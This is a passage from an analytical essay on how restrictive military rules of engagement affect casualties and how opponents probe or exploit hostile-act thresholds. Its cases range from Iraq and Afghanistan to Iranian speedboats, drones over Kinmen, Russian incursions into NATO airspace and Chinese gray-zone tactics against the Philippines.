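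The troops also went to more dangerous places. James Russell, an instructor at the Naval Postgraduate School who had done research in Afghanistan, told The Washington Times that casualties rose mainly because troops moved into Helmand province, which the Taliban had taken over. He said the troops had deliberately sought out the Taliban there and met much more violence. He thought the rules had complicated operations, but he knew of no way to show that the rules had raised casualties.

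The newspaper's own figures weaken the critics' case. By those figures, about 4 in every 1,000 American troops died in 2008 and about 6 in 2010. In 2011, when 419 died out of a force that peaked at 100,000, the rate fell back to about 4, although most of the restrictions were still in force. These rates are rough because troop numbers changed during each year. A critic could also reply that General Petraeus had by then stopped lower commanders from adding their own restrictions. Still, if the written rules had been the main cause of the increase, the rate should have stayed high.

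The rules reduced the use of air strikes and artillery, so they could still have caused some of the deaths in 2010, even if fighting in Helmand caused most of them. An annual death toll depends on both the number of fights and the danger of each one. A better measure would be the number of soldiers killed per hundred ambushes of similar size in the same districts, before and after the directive.

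### What followed when soldiers killed civilians in Iraq

The case for restraint has better data behind it, but those data measure only whether insurgents attack more after soldiers accidentally kill civilians.

Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), used records of violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 that give the location of each incident. Their data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles press reports. They found that insurgent violence rose in the weeks after the American-led coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians.

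When the coalition killed civilians, insurgent attacks rose modestly. Felter and Shapiro report that, in an average district, the median incident led to about two more attacks over the next two weeks. In a 2010 draft, Condra and Shapiro found that the effect lasted less than four weeks and was strongest in districts that were highly urban or had a mixed population.

One possible reason is that angry civilians stop helping the soldiers. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) tested this with declassified records of the tips that Iraqis gave coalition forces. Tips fell after government forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. Felter and Shapiro estimate the loss at about 1.6 tips per province in the week after a median incident, based on data from 2007 and early 2008. Although that number is small, a single tip can lead soldiers to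 a buried bomb.

Shaver and Shapiro rely on chance, because simply comparing violent districts with quiet ones would be misleading. Heavy fighting produces both dead civilians and more attacks. Suppose soldiers fire the same kind of shell in two similar firefights. One lands in an empty yard, and the other drifts 30 meters and kills a family. If chance alone decided which shell killed somebody, any later difference in tips between the two places is probably due to the deaths.

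Civilian deaths aren't entirely a matter of chance, though, because civilians are more likely to die when insurgents shoot from occupied houses. If a new group of fighters moves into a district, fights from people's homes and also attacks more often, civilian deaths and attacks will rise together even if nobody is taking revenge. The insurgents' exploitation of civilians would then make restraint look more useful than it is. Condra and Shapiro address part of this problem in the online supporting evidence for *Who Takes the Blame?*, where they show that their main results hold when they control for earlier trends in attacks and when they leave out Baghdad. Those checks would account for a district that was steadily getting worse, but not necessarily for one where a new group had just arrived.

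Concealed civilian deaths also make restraint look less useful than it is. *Strategic Reporting*, a formal model of how governments disclose the harm they do, implies that a government has most reason to conceal civilian deaths when those deaths greatly reduce its support. Official records would then list no civilian deaths in some districts where civilians had died and residents were turning against the government. Comparing these districts with ones where the government admitted deaths would understate the effect of civilian deaths. Reports from outside groups only partly solve the problem, since in the model they tend to miss more deaths when the government hides more. Condra and Shapiro's use of press reports helps, but those reports omit deaths that journalists never hear about.

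### Longer memories in Afghanistan

While the directive was in force, the NATO coalition's Counterinsurgency Advisory and Assistance Team studied the same question in Afghanistan. Felter and Shapiro describe the team's April 2010 study and say it later briefed senior commanders on it. After the coalition killed civilians, attacks on its forces rose and stayed higher for 14 weeks, much longer than in Iraq.

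Attacks on the coalition also rose when the Taliban killed civilians, though by much less than when the coalition did. In Iraq, insurgent killings of civilians had reduced violence. If the Afghan result is right, the Taliban risked less by fighting near civilians than Iraqi insurgents did, because the coalition suffered more attacks whichever side killed them. Afghans may have blamed the foreigners for bringing the war to their village, or the Taliban may simply have been on the offensive where they were killing civilians.

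The most widely reported number for Afghanistan needs correcting. PRI (2013), an American public radio network, described a working paper that analyzed 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes, and reported that each incident that harmed civilians led to an average of six more clashes. In the paper's revised abstract, the figure is one. One extra clash still matters, but a commander deciding whether to approve an air strike might reasonably treat one and six very differently.

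The evidence on informing in Afghanistan is mostly about insurgents harming civilians. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues found that Afghans responded to this harm by giving intelligence to the security forces. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on finding a factor that changes how much harm insurgents do but doesn't otherwise affect whether people inform. The finding suggests that civilians pay attention to who hurts them, but it doesn't measure how many tips NATO gained by holding its fire.

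Felter and Shapiro give an anecdote from the Garmsir district of Helmand. In January 2010, a crowd there heard that Americans had defaced a Koran and began throwing rocks and bricks at a group of Marines, several of whom suffered concussions. The rules of engagement would have allowed the Marines to use more force, but they didn't. The crowd went home after learning that the Taliban had planted the rumor. In the following months, the Marines' battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding homemade bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were.

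A disciplined battalion may be good at both calming crowds and finding bombs, so its restraint may not be why people gave it tips. If the Taliban hoped to provoke the Marines into shooting, as rumored, they were trying to benefit from a lack of restraint, and a strict rule protected the Marines against that. NATO's advisory team made a similar point when it wrote that "sometimes the most effective bullet is the bullet not fired". The British general Nick Carter proposed a medal for what commanders called "courageous restraint", but the idea never won much support.

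Many of these studies share authors. Shapiro worked on both Iraqi studies and on the Afghan study of informing, and Felter and Shapiro say that they and their colleagues produced much of the evidence. The studies agree on the main point, but they are less independent than a reader might assume from the number of papers.

### The cost that the studies leave out

These studies start from incidents in which someone used force and civilians died. They therefore leave out the incidents the critics complain about, in which an insurgent exploits a rule and soldiers hold their fire. For example, an insurgent shoots from a house, the troops ask for an air strike, a commander refuses, and the insurgent walks out the back without any civilian being killed.

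Suppose a rule stops 100 air strikes in a year. Each would have killed a small team of fighters, and 20 would also have killed civilians. If each incident that kills civilians leads to two extra attacks, as in the Iraqi data, the rule prevents 40 attacks. But the 100 teams are still alive, and if they carry out an average of 0.4 attacks each, the total number of attacks stays the same.

The studies estimate the two extra attacks per incident, but not whether a spared team would carry out more than the break-even 0.4. A team that plants bombs all summer will far exceed that number. If the insurgents could have replaced a dead team within a week, sparing it exposes the soldiers to very little extra danger. The break-even point depends heavily on the number of extra attacks per incident, and across the Afghan figures it ranges from 0.2 attacks per team with one extra attack to 1.2 with six.

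Exploitation adds only the harm from fighters who moved among civilians, or dropped their weapons, because they had learned the rule. Even a good estimate of what the surviving teams did would not isolate that harm, because some of them lived among civilians and would have been near them anyway. Measuring it requires data on how fighters behaved, not only on how often they attacked.

The best comparison would use districts where the rule changed and similar districts where it didn't. Afghanistan in 2009 came close, because according to Royal Air Force commanders, the directive only brought the coalition into line with existing British practice. Suppose that before July 2009, insurgents launched 20 percent of their attacks from occupied houses in both American and British districts, and that a year later the share was 35 percent in the American districts and 25 percent in the British ones.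 The 5-point rise in the British districts would suggest that insurgents everywhere had moved closer to civilians for some other reason, perhaps to avoid new drones. That would account for 5 of the 15 points in the American districts, and the other 10 would probably be a response to the American rule.

Timing would also help distinguish exploiting a rule from merely benefiting from it. If fighters merely benefit, more of them escape from the first day, and the number then stays about the same. If they exploit the rule, they need time to learn, so escapes should keep rising as more of them fight from houses. This increase might come at once if the rule is announced, but should take longer if it is secret, and the difference would give some idea of how much secrecy helps.

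Such a study would be hard to do well. Thousands of Marines arrived in Helmand in the same week as the directive, so researchers would have to leave out the districts they entered. Fighters also travel and talk to each other, so one who learned the American rule in one district might try to exploit it against British troops in the next. Researchers would need to know when and where attacks took place, where fighters shot from, and which requests for support commanders refused. A commander could make the study much easier by introducing a new rule in a few districts at a time, in random order.

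Studies of informing suggest that exploitation of restrictive rules would be worst where people support the insurgents. A fighter who hides in a village is safer from air strikes, but his neighbors can report him. Where they dislike the insurgents, each additional fighter creates another chance for a tip, and soldiers who avoid killing civilians are more likely to receive it. Where they support the insurgents, hiding carries little risk. Condra and Shapiro found no reaction against insurgents who killed civilians in the Sunni areas of Iraq. A restrictive rule could therefore help soldiers in some provinces and insurgents in others.

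### The turn against restrictive rules

In September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told hundreds of American generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that "we also don't fight with stupid rules of engagement". He called such rules "politically correct and overbearing" and promised to "untie the hands of our warfighters", as Just Security reported.

Part of the military had already been moving in this direction for a different reason. After two decades of fighting insurgents, it was preparing for large-scale combat against another major power. Modirzadeh (2025), a Harvard law professor, describes a style of legal advice that narrows the legal limits on commanders in such a war. She calls it "LSCO lawyering", after the abbreviation for large-scale combat operations. War on the Rocks summarizes the critics' argument that habits of restraint that go beyond the law will make soldiers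 hesitate, get some of them killed and weaken the force in a major war.

Felter and Shapiro's argument gives these critics some support. They retell a First World War story in which British soldiers were clearing Germans out of a French town. Shouting a warning before throwing a grenade into a cellar might save a French family, but it would also let any Germans inside shoot first. Felter and Shapiro think the warning may have been a moral duty, but that omitting it would have made little difference to the war. In Afghanistan, a family in a cellar might have known where the Taliban had buried a bomb and told the soldiers. The military benefits that researchers measured in Iraq and Afghanistan come largely from civilians' choices about whom to help, and those choices matter less when two armies are fighting over a front line.

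The critics' argument is weaker for wars in cities. War on the Rocks objects that a return to the legal basics overlooks the greater danger to civilians from large-scale combat in densely populated areas. Mosul was such a battle, with thousands of troops on each side and hundreds of thousands of people between them. An army that plans to govern a city afterward, or hand it to an ally, still needs the residents' cooperation.

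Schmitt and Jensen (2026) argue in *Law as "Friction"* that people who treat compliance with international law merely as a constraint misjudge its effects in war. The Iraqi data support this for insurgencies. A planner who counts the strikes a rule prevents but ignores the attacks that would have followed some of them will overestimate the rule's military disadvantages.

But obeying the law doesn't prevent those later attacks. The law permits accidental civilian deaths that are not excessive, and Shaver and Shapiro found that tips fell after government forces killed civilians inadvertently. A grieving family is unlikely to care whether the strike was legal. In a counterinsurgency, the strongest military argument is therefore often for the restrictions that commanders add on top of the law, which are the ones that critics of "overbearing" rules, such as Hegseth, most want to remove.

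Looser rules could also help researchers measure exploitation. If insurgents had been hiding among civilians because of the old restrictions, some should stop once hiding no longer protects them. Researchers would need to know which orders changed and when, which they can't learn from a speech. A speech may even distort a before-and-after comparison, because insurgents who watch it may change tactics at once, while the soldiers facing them are still following the old rules.

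## Encounter records: provocation just below the hostile-act threshold

At sea and in the air, opponents often approach in full view, and the defender usually records the date, the distance and who fired. Unlike the attack statistics from Iraq and Afghanistan, these records can show what an opponent did after learning the threshold for a hostile act.

A state that provokes a rival without attacking can learn where the rival's threshold lies and how fast the rival reacts. It can also tire out the rival's crews and make the rival use up expensive weapons. It may hope that the rival fires first and takes the blame. A single speedboat can serve all of these purposes, so it is often unclear which one was intended.

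### Fast boats in the Persian Gulf

The US Navy classed 23 encounters with Iranian forces as unsafe or unprofessional in 2015, 35 in 2016, and 14 in the first eight months of 2017, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US military official*. Nearly all the incidents at sea involved the Revolutionary Guard, which answers only to Iran's supreme leader. Navy Times (2018) reported that the Guard's speedboats carried heavy machine guns and rocket launchers and came within shooting range of American ships. In September 2016, seven Guard vessels approached a single American patrol ship.

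An American captain in this position has to judge hostile intent within seconds, because a boat doing 40 knots covers 100 meters in about five seconds. A crew planning to attack also looks much like one planning to turn away at the last moment. In July 2017, a US ship fired warning shots at an Iranian vessel that had come within 150 yards (137 meters), according to Israel National News. The next month, an Iranian drone flew within 30 meters of a fighter preparing to land on an aircraft carrier.

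Iranian crews could learn from these approaches what sequence of warnings an American ship gives and how close they could get before it fired. The approaches also kept American sailors at their guns. If a nervous captain had sunk a boat, Iran could have accused the United States of starting the fight. The American records describe only what the boats did, so we can't tell from them which of these gains the Revolutionary Guard wanted.

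The harassment then stopped. A Navy spokesman told Fox News in early 2018 that there had been no unsafe encounter since August and that the Iranians seemed to have made "a conscious decision to give us more space", but he wouldn't guess why. According to the Iran Primer, the harassment resumed in October 2018, five months after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal. Politics may explain that timing, though the number of encounters had also risen in 2016, the year the deal took effect. The Navy had not yet published any distance, so the harassment could evidently stop and resume for other reasons.

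### The 100-meter notice

In April 2020, Iranian vessels again maneuvered close to several American ships, and President Donald Trump threatened to fire on any Iranian vessel that harassed the Navy. In May, the Navy told mariners in the region to stay at least 100 meters from its ships. It warned that an armed vessel coming closer "may be interpreted as a threat" and face "lawful defensive measures", according to Seapower's *Navy Issues 100-Meter Standoff Warning in Central Command AOR*.

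About 11 months later, on the evening of April 26, 2021, three armed Guard speedboats approached two American patrol ships in the northern Gulf. They came within 68 yards (62 meters) of both, according to U.S. 5th Fleet's *IRGCN Interaction with U.S. Naval Vessels in the North Arabian Gulf* (2021). The boats ignored several warnings. USS Firebolt, one of the two ships, then fired warning shots, and the boats moved off to a safe distance, Crisis Group recorded. It was the second such incident that month, but the Americans had not fired during the first, which took place in daylight, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Fires Warning Shots Due to Latest Iranian Interference*.

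If publishing a distance encourages people to approach up to it, armed boats should have begun stopping just outside 100 meters, as people testing a checkpoint would. If it mainly prevents misunderstandings, fewer boats should have come within 100 meters. The boats in April 2021 came 38 meters inside that limit, which does not fit the first prediction, and they stayed there through repeated warnings, so they probably were not confused about where it was.

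The notice probably had little effect on Guard crews because the Navy had published a distance without committing itself to a response. A US official said the notice did not change the rules of engagement, according to Marianas Variety's *In veiled warning to Iran, US tells Gulf mariners to stay clear*. The point at which a captain would sink a boat therefore remained secret, and the crews had good reason to expect warning shots first, as in 2017. The published distance was also shorter than the 137 meters at which an American ship had fired warning shots that year. An Iranian officer could have taken the notice to mean that the Navy would now tolerate closer approaches, although captains and situations differ.

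The notice did make it harder for Iran to claim a mistake. According to Crisis Group (2020), a Pentagon spokesperson called it a "bright-line rule" that would be clearer to mariners in case of "claims of possible confusion". Schelling describes a prober who says it was an accident whenever he meets resistance, but after May 2020 the commander of an armed boat 62 meters from an American warship could no longer credibly say he hadn't known he was too close.

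A single boat's approach is too little evidence to judge the notice, and the Navy tends to publicize the worst encounters. A boat that turned away at 110 meters would probably not have made the news, whether its crew was obeying the notice or exploiting it. The Navy could use its radar tracks to check whether crews steer by the published distance. Suppose 20 armed boats a year came within 300 meters before the notice, and about two stopped between 100 and 130 meters. If 12 of 20 stopped there afterward, the crews were very probably steering by the published distance.

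The notice probably did help fishermen and merchant crews, who had no wish to alarm a warship and previously had no official distance to go by. Records of unsafe encounters don't show this benefit, because they don't include boats that kept their distance.

All of this happened before the United States and Iran went to war in 2026. The US Navy began a blockade on April 12. On May 4, American forces destroyed six small boats that the Guard had sent against ships under US escort (Ceder, 2026, *US forces disable Iranian-flagged tankers trying to cross blockade*). Three days later, Iran launched missiles, drones and small boats at three American warships, and the United States struck Iranian military facilities, although Trump said that a ceasefire was still in effect. In October, the Guard's navy announced that four vessels it had been tracking had been hit and three more had struck mines, and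 it threatened a wider response against American bases (Ramadan, 2026, *Iran's IRGC Navy says seven vessels hit, warns US of wider response*). American crews now have to assume that an armed Guard boat may be attacking, so a warning distance from 2020 is much less relevant.

### Drones over Kinmen

Taiwan governs the Kinmen islands, some of which lie within 10 miles of the Chinese city of Xiamen. In August 2022, during large Chinese military exercises around Taiwan, small commercial drones began flying over Kinmen and the Matsu islands farther north. Taiwan's soldiers responded with warning flares. On August 16, a drone filmed some of them throwing rocks at it, and people watched the video about 240 million times on the Chinese social network Weibo, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Gray Zone Activities Against Taiwan*. One viewer wrote that the soldiers "didn't even dare to shoot."

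On August 28, the Kinmen Defense Command announced that it would shoot down drones that ignored its warnings, Wu and Hetherington (2022) reported. Its spokesperson then described the whole procedure to PTS, Taiwan's public broadcaster: fire flares, report the drone, drive it away, and finally shoot it down. On August 30, soldiers fired live warning shots for the first time. Two days later, they shot down a drone over Lion islet after it ignored warning shots, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan downs ‘Chinese drone’ over outlying islet*.

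The Jamestown Foundation compiled the flights from press releases by Taiwan's defense ministry. Grouped by Taiwan's response, they look like this:

| Dates in 2022 | Taiwan's response | Recorded flights |
|---|---|---|
| August 3–9 | Warning flares | At least 28 |
| August 10–15 | No drones to respond to | 0 |
| August 16–29 | Rocks and flares, then a public threat to shoot | At least 3 |
| August 30–31 | Live warning shots | 7 |
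| September 1 | Soldiers shoot down a drone | 1 |
| September 2–12 | No further shoot-down | 3 |

The ministry's releases list no more flights until March 2024. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that the shoot-down effectively ended the campaign and that credible deterrence works against this kind of harassment.

The dates give this conclusion some support. Drones came on each of the five days after the public threat, and they kept coming after the live warning shots. After the shoot-down there were only three more flights. The operators apparently didn't believe that Taiwan would shoot one down until it did, which is understandable after a month of watching soldiers fire flares.

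But the biggest wave, at least 28 flights in a week, ended with the Chinese exercises on August 9, when Taiwan was still using only flares. The later wave was much smaller and might have ended anyway. Two days after the shoot-down, Xiamen also banned civilian drones for ten days, officially because of a trade fair, and it later tightened its controls permanently. The shoot-down deserves more credit if it made Chinese officials restrain their own citizens for fear of an escalation than if the trade fair was the real reason.

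It is also unclear who flew the drones. A Weibo user said he had flown the one that dropped a bag of food on Kinmen on September 2, as a protest. The Jamestown Foundation suspects that civilians flew some of the others, and could not establish whether the Chinese military flew any. A hobbyist making an entertaining video and an officer testing Taiwan's defenses would both exploit a rule against shooting, but the officer would care much more about exactly when the rule stopped applying.

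When the Kinmen command described its procedure, it also told drone operators that they could expect a flare before a bullet, just as drivers at Iraqi checkpoints could expect a laser first. On August 29, a drone about 200 meters from an islet turned back to Xiamen as soon as soldiers fired a flare. Its operator had lost nothing and could fly again the next day. Even an operator who misjudged when soldiers would shoot risked only a cheap machine, because the drone carried no pilot.

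China probably benefited most from the video. It made soldiers who followed their orders look helpless, and the Kinmen command had to explain publicly that they had been avoiding escalation. The flights also let Beijing deny that Taiwan had any airspace there. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said it was no surprise that Chinese drones were flying over Chinese territory. The Chinese coast guard uses its ships to press similar claims. China made little use of the chance to blame Taiwan for the first shot. Hu Xijin, a prominent Chinese commentator, had warned that Taiwan would "pay the price" for downing a drone, but after Taiwan downed one, he called for restraint and said that none of the drones belonged to the military.

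### Twelve minutes over Estonia

About 20 Russian drones entered Poland on September 10, 2025, and allied jets shot down four, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Bulks Up Air Defenses with ‘Eastern Sentry’* describes this as the first time the alliance had fought Russia in the air in collective self-defense. Nine days later, three Russian MiG fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace with their transponders off. Swedish, Finnish and Italian planes escorted them out without firing.

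*As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes* (Jozwiak, 2025) explains that NATO doesn't publish its rules of engagement, to keep enemies guessing. But officials told Jozwiak that pilots get permission to shoot at a drone much more easily than at a plane with a crew. Two of the officials thought Russia had sent the MiGs into Estonian airspace to test the alliance's response. If so, Russia moved within days from drones, which NATO had just shown it would shoot, to crewed jets, which it was unlikely to shoot. This looks like Russia exploiting the higher threshold for crewed planes, but Russian aircraft had already violated Estonian airspace four times that year, so the MiGs might have come anyway.

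Russia may have learned more from the debate afterward than from the flight. Bruno Tertrais, a French defense analyst, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that NATO's air policing rules did not provide for immediately shooting down any military aircraft that crossed the border. An official told Defense One (2025) that the decision to fire might rest with the pilot or go as high as NATO's supreme commander. Jozwiak reported that countries could attach their own conditions, so an Italian pilot over Poland might need approval from Rome. From these accounts, Russia could infer that a short incursion by a crewed plane would probably end before anyone had permission to shoot.

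Tertrais thought NATO was right not to fire, because the MiGs did not seem to threaten anything, but he thought it should threaten to fire next time. Advocates of a tougher line often cite Turkey, which shot down a Russian bomber in 2015 after the plane had spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. Turkey had its own air force and could decide alone to fire. Russia imposed sanctions, and relations improved six months later when Turkey's president expressed regret.

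### More freedom to fire

The allies have loosened their rules since then. In September 2025, Lithuania authorized its military to shoot down aircraft that violate its airspace in peacetime. Romania already had a similar law but hardened its response only after a Russian drone hit an apartment building in Galati in May 2026, injuring two people. A Romanian F-16 shot down a drone on July 24, and Romanian forces downed three more in the following weeks.

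The biggest change came at NATO's Ankara summit in July 2026, when the allies turned the Baltic air policing mission, which had mostly escorted Russian planes since 2004, into an air defense mission. Its pilots may now destroy "objects that pose a threat", according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO jets over the Baltics get authority to shoot down*. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* explains that authority to fire moved from national capitals to the supreme commander, who can delegate it to the pilot. Individual countries may still restrict their own jets. The new mission began on August 1, according to Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*.

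The allies announced that they had more freedom to shoot but did not publish what counts as a threat. DroneXL (2026) reported that shortly before the summit, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, still said the alliance preferred to escort out aircraft that posed no threat. A Russian pilot who flies straight and stays away from cities therefore has some reason to expect an escort, as the MiG pilots did.

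The first two drones that the mission's jets shot down, over Estonia in May 2026 and over Latvia in June, were probably Ukrainian drones that had strayed on their way to targets in Russia. Ukraine and the Baltic governments believe that Russia uses electronic jamming to send such drones into NATO airspace on purpose. If they are right, Russia can wear down the alliance without sending any aircraft of its own, because the allies use up missiles on Ukrainian drones and the public blames its own leaders for any that get through. Latvia's government fell after stray Ukrainian drones crashed at an oil facility in May.

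Drones can also cheaply drain the defender's budget. The Kyiv Independent compares a $400,000 air-to-air missile with the $35,000 Shahed drone it might destroy, a cost ratio of more than 11 to 1. Poland has begun receiving a system whose interceptor drones cost around $15,000 each, which would reverse the attacker's advantage if they usually hit. Federico Borsari, a security analyst, points out that even an expensive missile costs little compared with the damage a drone might do to a power plant.

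Many European governments held their fire because they feared Russia would treat them as parties to the war if they shot. Iulian Chifu, a Romanian analyst, says they got this idea from Moscow. Allied jets have shot down about a dozen drones since September 2025, some of them Ukrainian, and no war between Russia and NATO has followed. That should reduce the fear of shooting down drones, but it is weaker evidence about what Russia would do if a NATO pilot killed a Russian pilot.

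### Permission without a shot

Incursions continued after the rules changed. In November 2026, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). NATO jets tried twice to shoot one down over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). These incursions are weak evidence of whether the new rules deter Russia, because deterrence can't prevent accidents. A better test would count only the flights that Russia clearly steered, but governments often can't tell which those are.

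On November 20, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, Polish forces tracked 11 objects that might enter Poland. *Rockets and a drone. Several Russian objects entered Poland* (Jagnieża, 2026) reports that two missiles and a drone crossed the border and crashed without hurting anyone. Poland's defense minister called it "yet another Russian provocation". *Poland discloses why it didn’t shoot down Russian cruise missile* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a Swedish pilot had NATO's clearance to shoot down a cruise missile but did not.

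Three days later, a Russian drone briefly entered Poland and turned back toward Ukraine. Polish forces again had permission to fire. Their commanders decided against it because the drone was leaving and its wreckage might have fallen on people below, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drone Enters NATO Airspace*. Those people protected the drone much as human shields would, although nobody had put them there. An operator who noticed this could steer later drones over towns and turn them around after a few minutes, though one flight doesn't show that Russia has done so.

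In both cases the forces had permission to shoot, so the written rule no longer held them back. Russia, like the Taliban, sees only what its opponent does. Unless allied forces fire more often, Russian commanders may conclude that little has changed since the days of escorts.

Poland has since asked its allies to consider shooting down missiles heading for NATO territory while they are still over Ukraine. One of the November 20 missiles came down about 45 kilometers inside Poland, a distance that a cruise missile flying at 700 kilometers an hour covers in about four minutes. Firing earlier would give pilots more time and might keep wreckage away from Polish towns. It would also cross what an official from the alliance's eastern flank called "a line that the Alliance has been careful not to cross" (Safronov, 2026, *Poland Calls on NATO to Shoot Down Russian Missiles Over Ukraine*).

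The proposal needs every ally's agreement, and Rutte said on December 1 that the allies did not agree (B.T., *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine*, 2026). The next day, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Poland had the right to shoot the missiles down, probably in coordination with Ukraine (Katola, *After Russian missiles crash in Poland, Rubio backs Warsaw's right to down*, 2026). For now, Russia can learn from news reports that NATO has no agreed rule for firing before a missile reaches the border, but it can't be sure that Poland will wait for such a rule.

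## Encounter records: gray-zone tactics in the seas around China

Iranian speedboats and Russian jets are plainly military, so crews that meet them have to judge only their intent. In the seas around China, coast guard ships and fishing boats carry out much of the coercion. A navy that fires on a fishing boat looks like the aggressor, even if the boat has repeatedly rammed other vessels.

### Three fleets under one command

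In May 2014, China moved an oil rig into Vietnam's exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from a coast where a state controls fishing and drilling. Hundreds of Chinese ships guarded the rig in rings, with navy frigates at the center, coast guard ships around them and militia fishing boats on the outside. Militia crews harassed smaller Vietnamese boats, while the coast guard picked out weaker ships and rammed them. When the Vietnamese resisted, the coast guard protected the militia and the navy protected the coast guard. *China's maritime hybrid warfare* (Song-Pehamberger and Klein, 2026) describes this as the first successful use of the three fleets together.

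Vietnam would have had to use more force than the outer boats did to stop them, and would then have faced the next ring. Rahman (2019), reviewing the essay collection *China's Maritime Gray Zone Operations*, points out that this tactic leaves the other side to decide whether to escalate. If it does, China can answer with more force.

Some militia members work for fishing companies and take on missions for the state, so a foreign captain often can't tell whether a boat is on duty. A unit based in the disputed Paracel Islands is easier to recognize, because its 84 purpose-built vessels don't fish. Two contributors to the book think that the militia is too poorly equipped and trained for war, and that fixing this would spoil the qualities that make it useful in peacetime. Foreign crews would hesitate less to fire on militia boats that looked like warships.

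The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a marked vessel with a military commander and crew. That clearly covers China's navy ships, but it is less clear whether it covers a coast guard ship, and even less clear for a militia trawler. But a 2020 Chinese law lists both the militia and the armed police, which include the coast guard, as parts of the country's armed forces. Since 2018, the navy, coast guard and militia have all answered to the Central Military Commission.

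That makes it hard to accept a claim that USIP, an American peace research institute, found circulating on Philippine social media. The claim is that the Chinese coast guard is a civilian service, so its clashes with Filipinos have nothing to do with the Philippines' defense treaty with the United States. But even a navy crew can do many unpleasant things without attacking anyone, and most of the tactics at sea depend on this.

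### Blocking, swarming, lasers, water cannon and ramming

*Introducing China's Maritime Gray Zone Tactics Playbook* (Friis, 2023) reviews hundreds of incidents and identifies 18 core tactics. Five of these account for most of the well-known clashes, and each stays below a different threshold.

A crew can block another ship by crossing its path or copying its turns. Neither side uses force unless the blocked captain keeps going and the ships collide, and then each side can blame the other. Gomez (2023) reports in *US warns it will defend Philippines after Chinese vessels incidents* that Chinese ships blocked and collided with two Philippine vessels in October 2023, and that the United States renewed its warning that it would defend the Philippines.

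Swarming works like salami tactics, except that the small steps are all taken at once. In July 2023, the Philippine military spotted at least 48 Chinese fishing vessels near Reed Bank, a contested area west of the Philippine island of Palawan. One boat sitting in a fishing ground does nothing that would justify a military response, but a large group can keep everyone else out.

In February 2023, a Chinese coast guard vessel pointed a military-grade laser at a Philippine coast guard ship that was supporting a supply mission. A laser can dazzle the crew on a ship's bridge without damaging the ship. If the crew recover their sight, the victim has no wreckage or lasting injury to show the world.

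Ships carry water cannon to fight fires, and police use them on crowds, so spraying a ship looks more like policing than war. The crew can also adjust how much harm they do, from a near miss to a direct hit that breaks windows or equipment, which is useful for staying just below a threshold.

Ramming is the most dangerous of the five, because it can sink a ship. Doubt about intent keeps it below the threshold. In June 2019, a Chinese vessel sank a Philippine fishing boat at Reed Bank and left its 22 crew in the water until a Vietnamese boat rescued them. USIP counts this as coercion, but a careless crew that panicked and fled would have left the same evidence.

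### What counts as an armed attack on the Philippines

In their 1951 Mutual Defense Treaty, the Philippines and the United States each promised to act if the other suffers an armed attack, including one on its armed forces, public vessels or aircraft in the Pacific. For decades it was unclear whether "the Pacific" included the South China Sea. American officials said in 2019 that it did, and the two countries added in joint guidelines in 2023 that the promise covers coast guards. *US reaffirms 'ironclad' defense commitment to Philippines amid China tensions* (Oliquino, 2026) reports that the US government has kept to this position.

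The two governments have therefore settled where the treaty applies and which Philippine ships it protects, but they have never published a definition of "armed attack".

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. came closest to stating a red line in May 2024, at a security conference in Singapore. Asked whether China would cross one if its coast guard killed a Filipino, he replied that a Filipino citizen's death by a willful act would be "very, very close to what we define as an act of war", and that the Philippines would respond accordingly. He added that he believed the country's treaty partners held the same standard, according to BenarNews' *Marcos condemns Beijing’s ‘assertive’ moves in the South China Sea*.

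The statement extended protection to fishermen, who sail on private boats, not the public vessels that the treaty names. But China could also learn from it that, under Marcos's standard, a Chinese crew could injure a Filipino on purpose or kill one by accident without committing an act of war. Marcos also kept some discretion by saying "very close", and he could only say what he believed the United States' position was.

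### Knives and an ax at Second Thomas Shoal

Second Thomas Shoal is a reef west of Palawan. In 1999, the Philippines deliberately ran an old navy ship, the BRP Sierra Madre, aground there, and Filipino sailors have lived on it ever since. Grounding the ship was a clever move of the kind Altman describes in the Berlin crisis. China can't remove the ship without using force against a Philippine navy crew, so it tries to block its supplies.

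On June 17, 2024, less than three weeks after Marcos spoke, Chinese coast guard crews rammed and boarded the navy boats on a supply mission. They punctured the boats with bladed weapons. They took seven automatic rifles, the sailors' phones and the boats' engines, according to Manila Bulletin. Daily Tribune (2024) reported that eight Filipinos were hurt, including one who lost a thumb.

Four days later, the president's executive secretary, Lucas Bersamin, said the clash was "probably a misunderstanding or an accident" and that the government wasn't ready to call it an armed attack. He told reporters he had seen a bolo (a large knife) and an ax, "nothing beyond that", according to GMA News' *Palace*. The national security adviser, Eduardo Año, called China's conduct an illegal use of force but said it did not meet the definition of an armed attack in either the treaty or the UN Charter, according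 to *China's actions in WPH not ‘armed attack’ by int'l definition*.

Three days after Bersamin described the clash as an "accident", Defense Secretary Gilberto Teodoro announced that the government had concluded that China acted deliberately. He called the clash "an aggressive and illegal use of force", according to *China used illegal force to stop Ayungin mission* (2024). The Carnegie Endowment took the contradiction as a sign that the president's security team was divided. The military had also run the mission without its usual coast guard escorts and waited a day to comment.

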